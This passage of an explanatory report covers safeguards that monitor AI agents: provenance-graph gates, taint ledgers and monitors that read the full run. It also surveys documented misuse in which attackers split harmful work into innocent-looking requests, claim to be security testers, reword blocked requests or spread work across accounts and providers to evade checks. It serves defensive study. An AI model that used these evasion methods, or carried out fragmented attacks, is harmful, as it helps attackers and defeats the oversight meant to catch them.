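A provenance graph of this run has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that used its result. Arrows lead from the certificate to the note and from the note to the email, and the public document is not on this path. If the agent had emailed only the public document, no path would lead from the certificate to the email. The history would still contain a private read and an outside email, so a crude monitor reading it might raise an alarm.

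An attack graph shows what an attacker could do, while a provenance graph shows what happened in one run. In both, the safeguard looks for a path between two points.

According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, a full record of a tool call includes the tool, the values passed to it, the result, and the later steps that used the result. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) turns such records into a graph by drawing an arrow to each call from the user's prompt or the earlier call that supplied its values. It treats a value of unknown origin as hostile.

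The hard part is working out which steps depend on which. A system that can't do this could assume that each step depends on all earlier ones, but then every 20-step run would have 190 dependencies, whatever the agent did. *GRADE* (2026), a study of agent reliability, found that graphs built on this assumption contain little information beyond the length of the run.

### How G-CARB decides when to stop an agent

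G-CARB is a gate that gives each action a score between 0 and 1 before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a threshold, the gate stops the run and hands control to a person or an isolated test environment.

The gate first builds a graph of the records so far, each made up of an action and its result. It draws an arrow between two records if, for instance, they share an identifier, the later action names the earlier result as an input, or exact text from the earlier result reappears. It does not connect two records just because one came before the other in the run.

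The gate then selects the records to score. If the proposed action would send something out and a path leads from a private source to that action, the gate keeps only the records on such paths. Otherwise, it keeps the proposed action and everything that action depends on.

The score is a sum of fixed weights for about a dozen features, so the gate doesn't need a language model. An outside email starts at 0.37, ignoring the less relevant features. If private data reaches the email along a path, the private record adds 0.10 and the path adds 0.52, for a total of 0.99.

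Now suppose the agent has read the certificate but emails only the public document. The graph leaves out the certificate, so the score stays at 0.37. With the full history, it rises to 0.63, because the weights penalise an outgoing action that follows a private read even when nothing connects them. A threshold of 0.5 would stop this harmless email only if the scorer received the full history. A threshold of 0.8 would let the email through either way and still stop the leak.

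Yu and colleagues measure harm with a separate ledger that covers every action the agent carried out, including those the graph left out. The ledger records private data leaving the system and several kinds of harmful action, such as payments, that an attacker requested through hidden instructions. A run counts as harmful if any such event happens before the gate stops it, even if the damage is repaired later. The ledger can therefore count a leak that the gate let through because the graph missed a connection.

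### The threshold and its guarantee

To choose the threshold, the researchers take n recorded runs in which the agent worked without the gate. For each possible threshold λ, they work out where the gate would have stopped each run and count the runs, H(λ), in which harm had already happened. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(H(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the risk budget, the largest share of harmful runs that the operator will accept. With 492 recorded runs and a budget of 5%, at most 23 of them may be harmful. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next run is harmful too. It also means 492 runs can't support a budget below 1/493, or about 0.2%.

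The method, conformal risk control, guarantees that the chance of recorded harm in the next run is at most α. This chance is an average over both the possible batches of recorded runs and the next run, so it can exceed α for a particular batch.

Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but the new run and the recorded runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. An attacker who learns about the gate and changes tactics would break this assumption. The rules for scoring and for recording harm must also stay fixed, and the gate must not warn the agent before stopping it, because a warning could change what the agent does next.

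The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger records. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors, and it detects leaked data by looking for exact copies of planted markers.

### Rare harmful steps, common harmful runs

A safeguard could instead limit the share of harmful steps. Yu and colleagues prove that this share can be low even when many runs end in harm.

Suppose every run has 20 steps, and in 40% of runs the last step leaks data. Only one step in 20 is harmful in those runs, so even the runs that leak data stay within a limit of 5% harmful steps. More generally, suppose the limit is a share α of steps, each run has K steps, with K at least 1/α, and a share p of runs end with one harmful step. The share of harmful steps in any run is then at most 1/K, which is no more than α, while p can be anywhere between α and 1.

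The same thing happened in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does routine tasks for a user while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Without a gate, 13.3% of one agent's runs and 22.5% of another's were harmful. A gate calibrated to keep harmful steps below 5% did so, with rates of 2.7% and 3.4%. But 13.3% and 15.4% of runs were still harmful, which was no improvement for the first agent. This gate also scored only the proposed action, so the step-based limit may not be the only reason it failed.

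The second half of the proof assumes that a harmful run and a harmless run get the same scores up to and including the decisive action. The gate must then let that action through equally often in both. If it does so with probability q, and a share p of the runs are harmful, the overall rate of harm is p × q. To keep this from exceeding α, q must be at most α/p. With p at 40% and α at 5%, the gate can let through at most one such action in eight, so it has to block at least 87.5% of the harmless ones. The gate needs evidence that distinguishes the two runs, which could come from a graph or from the full history.

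### Random records did about as well

Yu and colleagues collected 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two small agents, based on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They repeatedly split the runs at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. The gates they calibrated on whole runs kept average harm below the budget, whether or not they used the graph.

The graph did let the agents finish more work. With a budget of 5%, the first agent completed about 10 percentage points more of its tasks than when the scorer received the full history. With a budget of 10%, the second agent completed about 8 points more.

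However, the agents did about as well when the scorer received the same number of earlier records chosen at random instead of the graph's selection. Leaving out private records or attackers' instructions lowers the score, so the gate stops fewer runs, whether or not the remaining records are relevant. On this benchmark, the gain therefore seems to come from giving the scorer fewer records, not from tracking how they depend on each other.

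The gates also stopped the agents from completing many of their tasks. With a 5% budget and random records, the first agent completed 16.8% of its tasks, down from 43.6% without a gate, and the second completed almost none.

In a small live check, the graph-based gate stopped nearly the same proportion of runs with an attack (22 of 48) as without one (7 of 16). The check was meant only to confirm that the live software gave the same scores as the offline version, and many of the attacked runs might have ended harmlessly anyway.

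The comparison is also a poor test of monitors that read the full history, because these are usually language models. A language model might detect that the certificate is unrelated to the public email, which a sum of fixed weights can't do.

### Constructed cases where the graph helped

The graph's advantage appeared in runs that the researchers built themselves. One set has 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resemble them. Some of the harmless runs send only public data, some read private data but send nothing, and some do both without connecting the two. All the gates stopped every leak, but they differed in how much harmless work they interrupted (with a budget of 10%):

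| Records given to the scorer | Leaks stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action only | 100% | 67% |
| Random records, as many as the graph selects | 100% | 67% |
| Recent records only | 100% | 33% |
| Full history | 100% | 33% |
| Records selected by the graph | 100% | 0% |

A second set has 2,000 runs in which the agent alternates between private work and an unrelated task. The full-history gate stopped every run. The graph-based gate and the gate that scored only the proposed action both stopped just the 39% of runs that were harmful. Only the graph-based gate did well on both sets.

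The dependencies between steps were easy to find in these runs because the agent passed along both an identifier for the private record and text from it. The researchers then hid these clues from the gate. The gate still found every leak when either clue remained, but when both were hidden it found none, and the leaks went ahead as if there were no gate.

An agent could remove the exact text by accident by summarising a document in its own words. Missing arrows can also make a gate too strict. When the researchers deleted 20% of the arrows in the second set and recalibrated the threshold, the gate stopped every run.

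### When the data changes form

*Cordon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a log containing a secret and then prepares to post the summary in a company chat. The summary depends on the log even if it no longer contains the secret's exact text. *Cordon* therefore records an arrow whenever one result influenced another.

A program still has to detect that influence. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), compares the meaning of texts as well as their wording, so it can follow data that an agent has rewritten or shortened. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), while an older method that tracks labels scored 0.52. The same paper introduced the benchmark, so these scores may not carry over to other data. Comparing meanings can also link two texts just because they share a subject.

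In *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), matching exact text and file names stopped some honest copying and missed altered data. The paper's gate refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, with eight refusals in total. Five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two resulted from misleading matches between file names, and one was correct under the rules. In another test, the gate refused an agent's request, but the agent then got a reworded version past the content check.

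Zhang and colleagues also say that a defence against decomposition attacks should have "decomposition invariance", meaning that it reaches the same verdict on a harmful task however someone divides the task into actions. They have not shown that their gate has this property. They propose testing for it by keeping the harmful effect and the rules fixed while varying the number of steps and where they take place, including across sessions.

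### Rules with and without memory

In a study of programming agents, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared rules with different amounts of memory. They tested them on 12 attacks with five stages each and on 12 harmless programming jobs:

| Safeguard | Attacks blocked | Harmless jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without memory | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
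| Rules with one bit of memory | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Rules with labels and a provenance ledger | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The rules without memory check each action against a list of the tools, folders and websites the agent may use. The one-bit version also records whether the agent has read anything untrusted or sensitive. Once the agent has, it may no longer edit files, run tests or use the network. Ten of the harmless jobs began with outside material such as a bug report, so this safeguard stopped them as soon as the agent tried to do any work.

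The third safeguard, a ledger, gives every agent and file two labels, one for how far to trust its contents and one for whether they are sensitive. An agent that reads a sensitive file is labeled sensitive, and so is anything it writes afterwards. In one attack, an agent put an altered copy of a secret in a shared file, and a second agent read the file and sent the contents to an approved website. Each action was within the rules. With the ledger, the second agent inherited the "sensitive" label from the file and could no longer use the network.

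Unlike exact matching, this approach has the advantage of not needing to recognise the secret's text. But labels also spread to harmless files, so somebody has to decide when to clear them. The harmless jobs in the test included explicit points at which the system or a person could relax a label. Real work might not have such clear points, and the safeguard could then stop more harmless work.

Memory accounts for only part of the improvement from 8 attacks caught to 12. Two of the four attacks that the first safeguard missed relied on the contents of a file, such as a program disguised as something else. Unlike the first safeguard, the other two inspected files, so a file scanner without memory could have caught both of those attacks.

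The test also included few attacks, so the true blocking rate could be anywhere from 35% to 90% for the rules without memory, and as low as 74% for the ledger. These estimates treat the attacks as a random sample, but the researchers designed the attacks, the harmless jobs and the ledger themselves.

Hegelich and colleagues' results show that memory helps, but not whether a ledger works better than a history, because they did not test a language model that reads the whole run. Updating the ledger certainly takes less computation than rereading the conversation, at about 24 millionths of a second per step, even in runs of 50 steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another way to add memory to rules, which is to check each action against everything it depends on, including steps by other agents. The rules are written in Datalog, the language that MulVAL uses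 for networks.

### A graph of what should happen

A safeguard can also use a graph as a plan. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model read the user's request before the agent started and list the tools the job needs, the limits on their use, and the steps that must come first. A simple program then checked every call against this plan.

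On recorded AgentDojo runs, the plan reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The plain list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while the rules about order, which are the arrows of the graph, caused the most flags on harmless tasks. Shavit also tested a version that dropped the rules about order and exempted lookups of the user's own data. That version flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded in 4.3% of runs.

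These figures assume that an agent doesn't look for another route after a blocked call. The method also relies on the user's request being honest, so in a decomposition attack the plan would permit the steps the attacker wants.

### A language model that reads every call

SciTrace is a safeguard for agents that carry out scientific research. Before each tool call, a language model reads the proposed call and all the earlier ones, without a dependency graph, and judges whether they form a dangerous sequence.

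*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its monitor on 80 runs in which an older monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. SciTrace flagged at least one call in 63 of them (78.8%). It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14 runs.

No human experts confirmed that the 80 runs were dangerous. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. The benchmark also consists of risky tasks, so there is no false-positive rate for ordinary research to compare with the 78.8%.

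SciTrace can also flag a call because the research request itself looks harmful. The figure counts those flags as successes too, so it doesn't measure only how well SciTrace recognises dangerous combinations. When the researchers gave dangerous combinations no weight in the score, the share of safe tool calls fell from 92.5% to 86.0%. That was still well above the older system's 78.1%, so other parts of SciTrace produced much of the improvement.

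SciTrace made the research process 37% to 44% slower, which Swaminathan and colleagues consider acceptable for work that isn't urgent. The 80 runs averaged only 3.5 tool calls, so they contained little irrelevant history for a graph to remove. A graph should help more in runs with hundreds of steps, where rereading everything is slow and unrelated private data is more likely to appear.

The small office study by Ahad and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, rules that follow data flagged two more attack plans than a checker that read the whole plan, but with only 14 plans, that difference could easily be due to chance.

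### Where the record ends

Provenance tracking suits leaks better than requests for knowledge or code, because most of these provenance systems need a source they can mark as private or untrusted and an outgoing action they can check. The leak of customer records in the office example has both. But when somebody asks a chatbot several technical questions, the model may read nothing private, and its only outgoing action is to answer the user.

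Tracking dependencies might still help with split tasks that leave traces in shared files or databases, as in DecompBench. A ledger like the one for programming agents could in principle link requests from different accounts through the files they touched, which a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't do.

A system can also miss events on its own machines. In one deployment that Zhang and colleagues describe, a tool's effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool finished, and the log contained no record of it.

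The record has a larger gap when a person moves the data between steps. If an attacker copies an answer from one conversation into another, a graph like Agent-Sentry's shows the next step as depending on the user's prompt and loses the link to the earlier answer. If the attacker takes the answer to another company's model, each company has only part of the chain. If the attacker combines the answers in a document at home, the step that makes them harmful happens outside every provider's system, so no provider can record it.

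## Does this misuse happen in practice, and what have providers done?

Attackers do split harmful tasks into requests that look innocent. Since October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company Cisco have published cases that range from malicious software to guided weapons. In response, providers now watch accounts as well as individual outputs, and ask some users to prove who they are. An attacker with several accounts, or with access to several companies' models, can still escape much of this monitoring and identity checking.

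### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms "a handful of successful intrusions".

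The group used a decomposition attack made up of actions instead of answers. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the copies that carried them out had no access to the wider purpose. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results from many sessions.

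Besides splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to Claude's cooperation, so the case doesn't show whether splitting alone would have worked.

Anthropic is also unclear about whether Claude or the surrounding software split the attacks into tasks. In one passage, it describes Claude dividing them into tasks for other copies of itself, but in another it describes the software managing the attack. If a copy of Claude divided the attacks, it saw more of them than the other copies did, and a monitor reading its conversation would have had more evidence than one reading a single task.

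The "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, much too fast for a person typing. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It gives no date for the group's first request, so we can't tell how long the campaign went unnoticed. Request volume also wouldn't expose somebody who asked six questions in a month.

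Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same intruders, though it did publish such traces for some of its 2026 cases. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and cites the pace and volume of requests as evidence, but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

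Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure misuse uplift. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and skilled people might have done the same work without Claude, but more slowly. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

### Building blocks for malware

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's report, describes a purer example of splitting. ChatGPT refused when Russian-speaking criminals directly asked for help with malicious software, including programs that steal passwords. They then asked for pieces of code that were "not inherently malicious", and OpenAI believes they assembled the pieces elsewhere.

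That last step is an inference, because OpenAI couldn't observe what happened outside its service. The users had posted about their activities in a Telegram channel for criminals, which gave OpenAI some outside evidence about who they were. OpenAI found no sign that its models gave the users abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. The models may have saved them time, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

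Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, allows a rough comparison between direct and split requests from the same attacker, an Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious direct requests, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently when the user fragmented the work" and continued it in later, smaller sessions.

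This fits the results from DecompBench, but Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the difference in this case is unknown.

### Missiles, purchases and dating apps

In another of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile. The group used Claude Code to write guidance software and split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

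Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group. But by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban couldn't undo all of the group's gains.

In a third case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy European goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic describes the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches as "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. The briefings did little to obtain the goods, but they showed what the other requests were for. A monitor that connected the briefings to the price requests could have detected the misuse much more easily than one that read only the price requests.

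Sometimes a provider can't find the harm even by reading every conversation. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these characters, who had talked to at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service. Although nobody had split up a task, the harm was still compositional, because the deception depended on the company telling its customers that the characters were real, and that didn't appear in the exchanges.

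### What attackers' own logs contain

A provider normally sees only how people use its own models. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, had prompt logs from several companies' coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These agents leave logs on their users' computers, and hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

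Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that attackers got past safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files. Mascellino's news report on the study, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (2026), presents this as the main finding. But Talos describes splitting as one of several methods, and gives more prominence to attackers who claimed to have permission. It doesn't count how often attackers used each method.

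The clearest example of splitting in the study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that can carry out a break-in without human help. It has more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written plans for different stages, and no agent has the full objective. Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of resistance from the models. But the operators also disguised their instructions in other ways, so splitting may not have been the only reason for the lack of resistance.

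Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little, but they had some effect in some of its own cases. Several models would not test a company's systems without proof of permission. In another case, a model refused to keep helping an attacker who wanted to flood websites with traffic, but it had already delivered the basic tool, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. As in the monitoring benchmarks, the model recognised the purpose only after it had provided useful help.

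Talos also had trouble telling criminals from legitimate security testers, even with long records of their conversations. One Brazilian user had test spreadsheets and a report from a security company, but also told the model to find real passwords. Whether such a person has permission often depends on a contract that the monitor can't see, so a way to check the user's claim may be more useful than a longer history.

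### How common is it?

None of these publications estimates what share of misuse involves split tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) comes closest, with a general statement that the hacking activity in its cases "generally involved making otherwise innocuous requests" and probably using the answers elsewhere. But innocuous requests aren't always pieces of a task that a model would refuse, since a criminal may also want help with something ordinary, such as a website.

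Counts of banned accounts don't show whether this misuse happens in practice either. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes propaganda and scams as well as hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over one year. It classified 13,873 observations with MITRE ATT&CK, whose categories describe what the attackers were doing, such as writing malware, and not how they divided the work into requests.

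The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample wasn't random. The share of attackers they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The finding most relevant to attack graphs concerns the espionage group, which received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to how the group linked its steps together and let Claude carry them out. This supports the main argument for attack graphs, but it is only one case. The score is also Anthropic's own measure of how concerning an attacker is, and it does not measure how much harm the combination added.

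The published cases also leave out attackers who were never detected. Anthropic caught the espionage group partly because it was so active, and found a Russian propaganda operation after a tip from outside investigators. A patient attacker whose requests all look ordinary is less likely to be caught, so the published cases probably underrepresent the best-hidden attacks by an unknown amount.

Splitting may also become more common without any intention to deceive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from basic prompts to frameworks with many autonomous agents. Such frameworks divide work for efficiency. In one of Anthropic's cases, a lead agent divided the scouting of targets and the work that follows a break-in among many agents working in parallel. The safeguards on each agent then have to deal with fragments,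 whether or not the attacker wanted to hide anything.

### From single outputs to accounts

Providers now judge more than one message at a time. Anthropic's safeguard against jailbreaks checks exchanges instead of isolated prompts. OpenAI's investigations focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

A check on a single exchange can still start a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

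In other cases, the amount and variety of traffic reveal its purpose. The Google Threat Intelligence Group identified over 100,000 prompts in a campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning ability, and the breadth of the questions suggested this aim. Google (2026) reports that it disabled accounts associated with the misuse it found and strengthened its models and security controls.

Detecting a split attack in progress seems less advanced. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues still described signals for multistep attacks as under development. By then, Anthropic's most capable models could block some prohibited requests in real time, such as those for ransomware, but this too checks requests individually.

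The companies' threat reports give the number of bans, accounts and operations, but not the detection rate for split attacks or the share of honest users whom account-level checks wrongly flag. In experiments, most of the users flagged by a monitor that kept a record of suspicious requests were still honest. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than a provider can review. Without comparable figures from real services, readers can't tell from the number of bans how much of this misuse the safeguards stop.

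### Verified access for sensitive work

Stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did during the break-in at Hugging Face. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this the "safety penalty". Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should be able to choose its own guardrails. That would help defenders, but criminals could also choose weak guardrails unless somebody checks who is asking for them.

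Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defensive security workers continue to use its models for work that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Two of its cases support this argument. Researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons, and the biology classifier didn't block most of it. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine a user's intent in such fields.

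Verification has a similar limit, because it shows who a user is but not what they will do with the answers. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. Some might well have passed an identity check if they had lived in a country that Anthropic serves.

Trusted access also gives attackers something to steal. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. Other groups have also targeted trusted-access programmes. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring approved users, although false alarms should be easier to resolve when it knows who they are.

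### Who keeps the history?

A provider can compare today's request with last month's only if it has stored last month's request or some record of it. Some services promise "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep the content of a customer's prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to need this. The platform behind the virus research used such a service to hide what its users were asking, and those users continued to reach Claude through similar services after Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

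Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data, along with information about accounts and institutions. But looking for the few worrying projects means examining harmless ones too, which reduces privacy. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

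Stored conversations can also expose people who never chose the service. According to Anthropic, several Chinese AI companies secretly passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names, company data and working passwords. The more of this data a provider stores, the more a break-in could expose.

A provider could reduce the privacy risk by storing only the most suspicious requests, as the monitor in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses does, but it could then miss some attacks.

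### One person, several accounts

Account histories are useful only if each account belongs to one person or group. The Iranian user who split up the surveillance work spread free accounts over 16 organisations on Anthropic's service. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

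The opposite problem occurs when one account serves many people. An account that Anthropic investigated for virus research turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that treated this history as one person's work could mistake harmless requests from different customers for parts of a single attack.

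Stolen access keys make the record misleading in another way. For a month, a French-speaking political hacker used only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed the requests in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic's records would have listed each of the attacker's requests under an innocent customer's name.

Anthropic tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them, using signs such as irregular activity and connections to known resellers. When it suspects abuse, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This makes new accounts more expensive but doesn't keep determined people out. The operator of the virus research platform regained access within days of the ban and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Experimental monitors that group similar conversations across accounts could help, but they still miss many attacks.

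### Several providers, and models nobody watches

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. The virus research platform did this automatically, sending a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records would then lack the requests that best revealed the purpose of the work.

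The companies have responded mainly by sharing what they find. OpenAI passes technical indicators to industry partners, and Anthropic informed other AI companies about the virus research platform and the dating apps. Sharing can help a company find its part of an operation that someone else has already discovered. It helps less when every company has only innocent-looking pieces, because none has a reason to alert the others. They could look for such attacks by pooling their users' conversations, but that would make the privacy problem much worse.

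Nobody can ban an attacker from a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese defence researcher ran such a model alongside Claude while building software to choose military targets. Talos describes another attacker who was refused, switched to a model without safeguards, and quickly got the work done. In both cases, the provider's record would contain only part of the attacker's activity.

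Safeguards can still reduce harm if they leave an attacker with weaker help. Anthropic reports that a researcher planning work on more dangerous bird flu viruses used only its weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such requests. It estimates that Claude's contribution was mainly clerical. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the reasoning is sound as long as the alternatives are much less capable. The benefit shrinks as the models attackers can run themselves improve.
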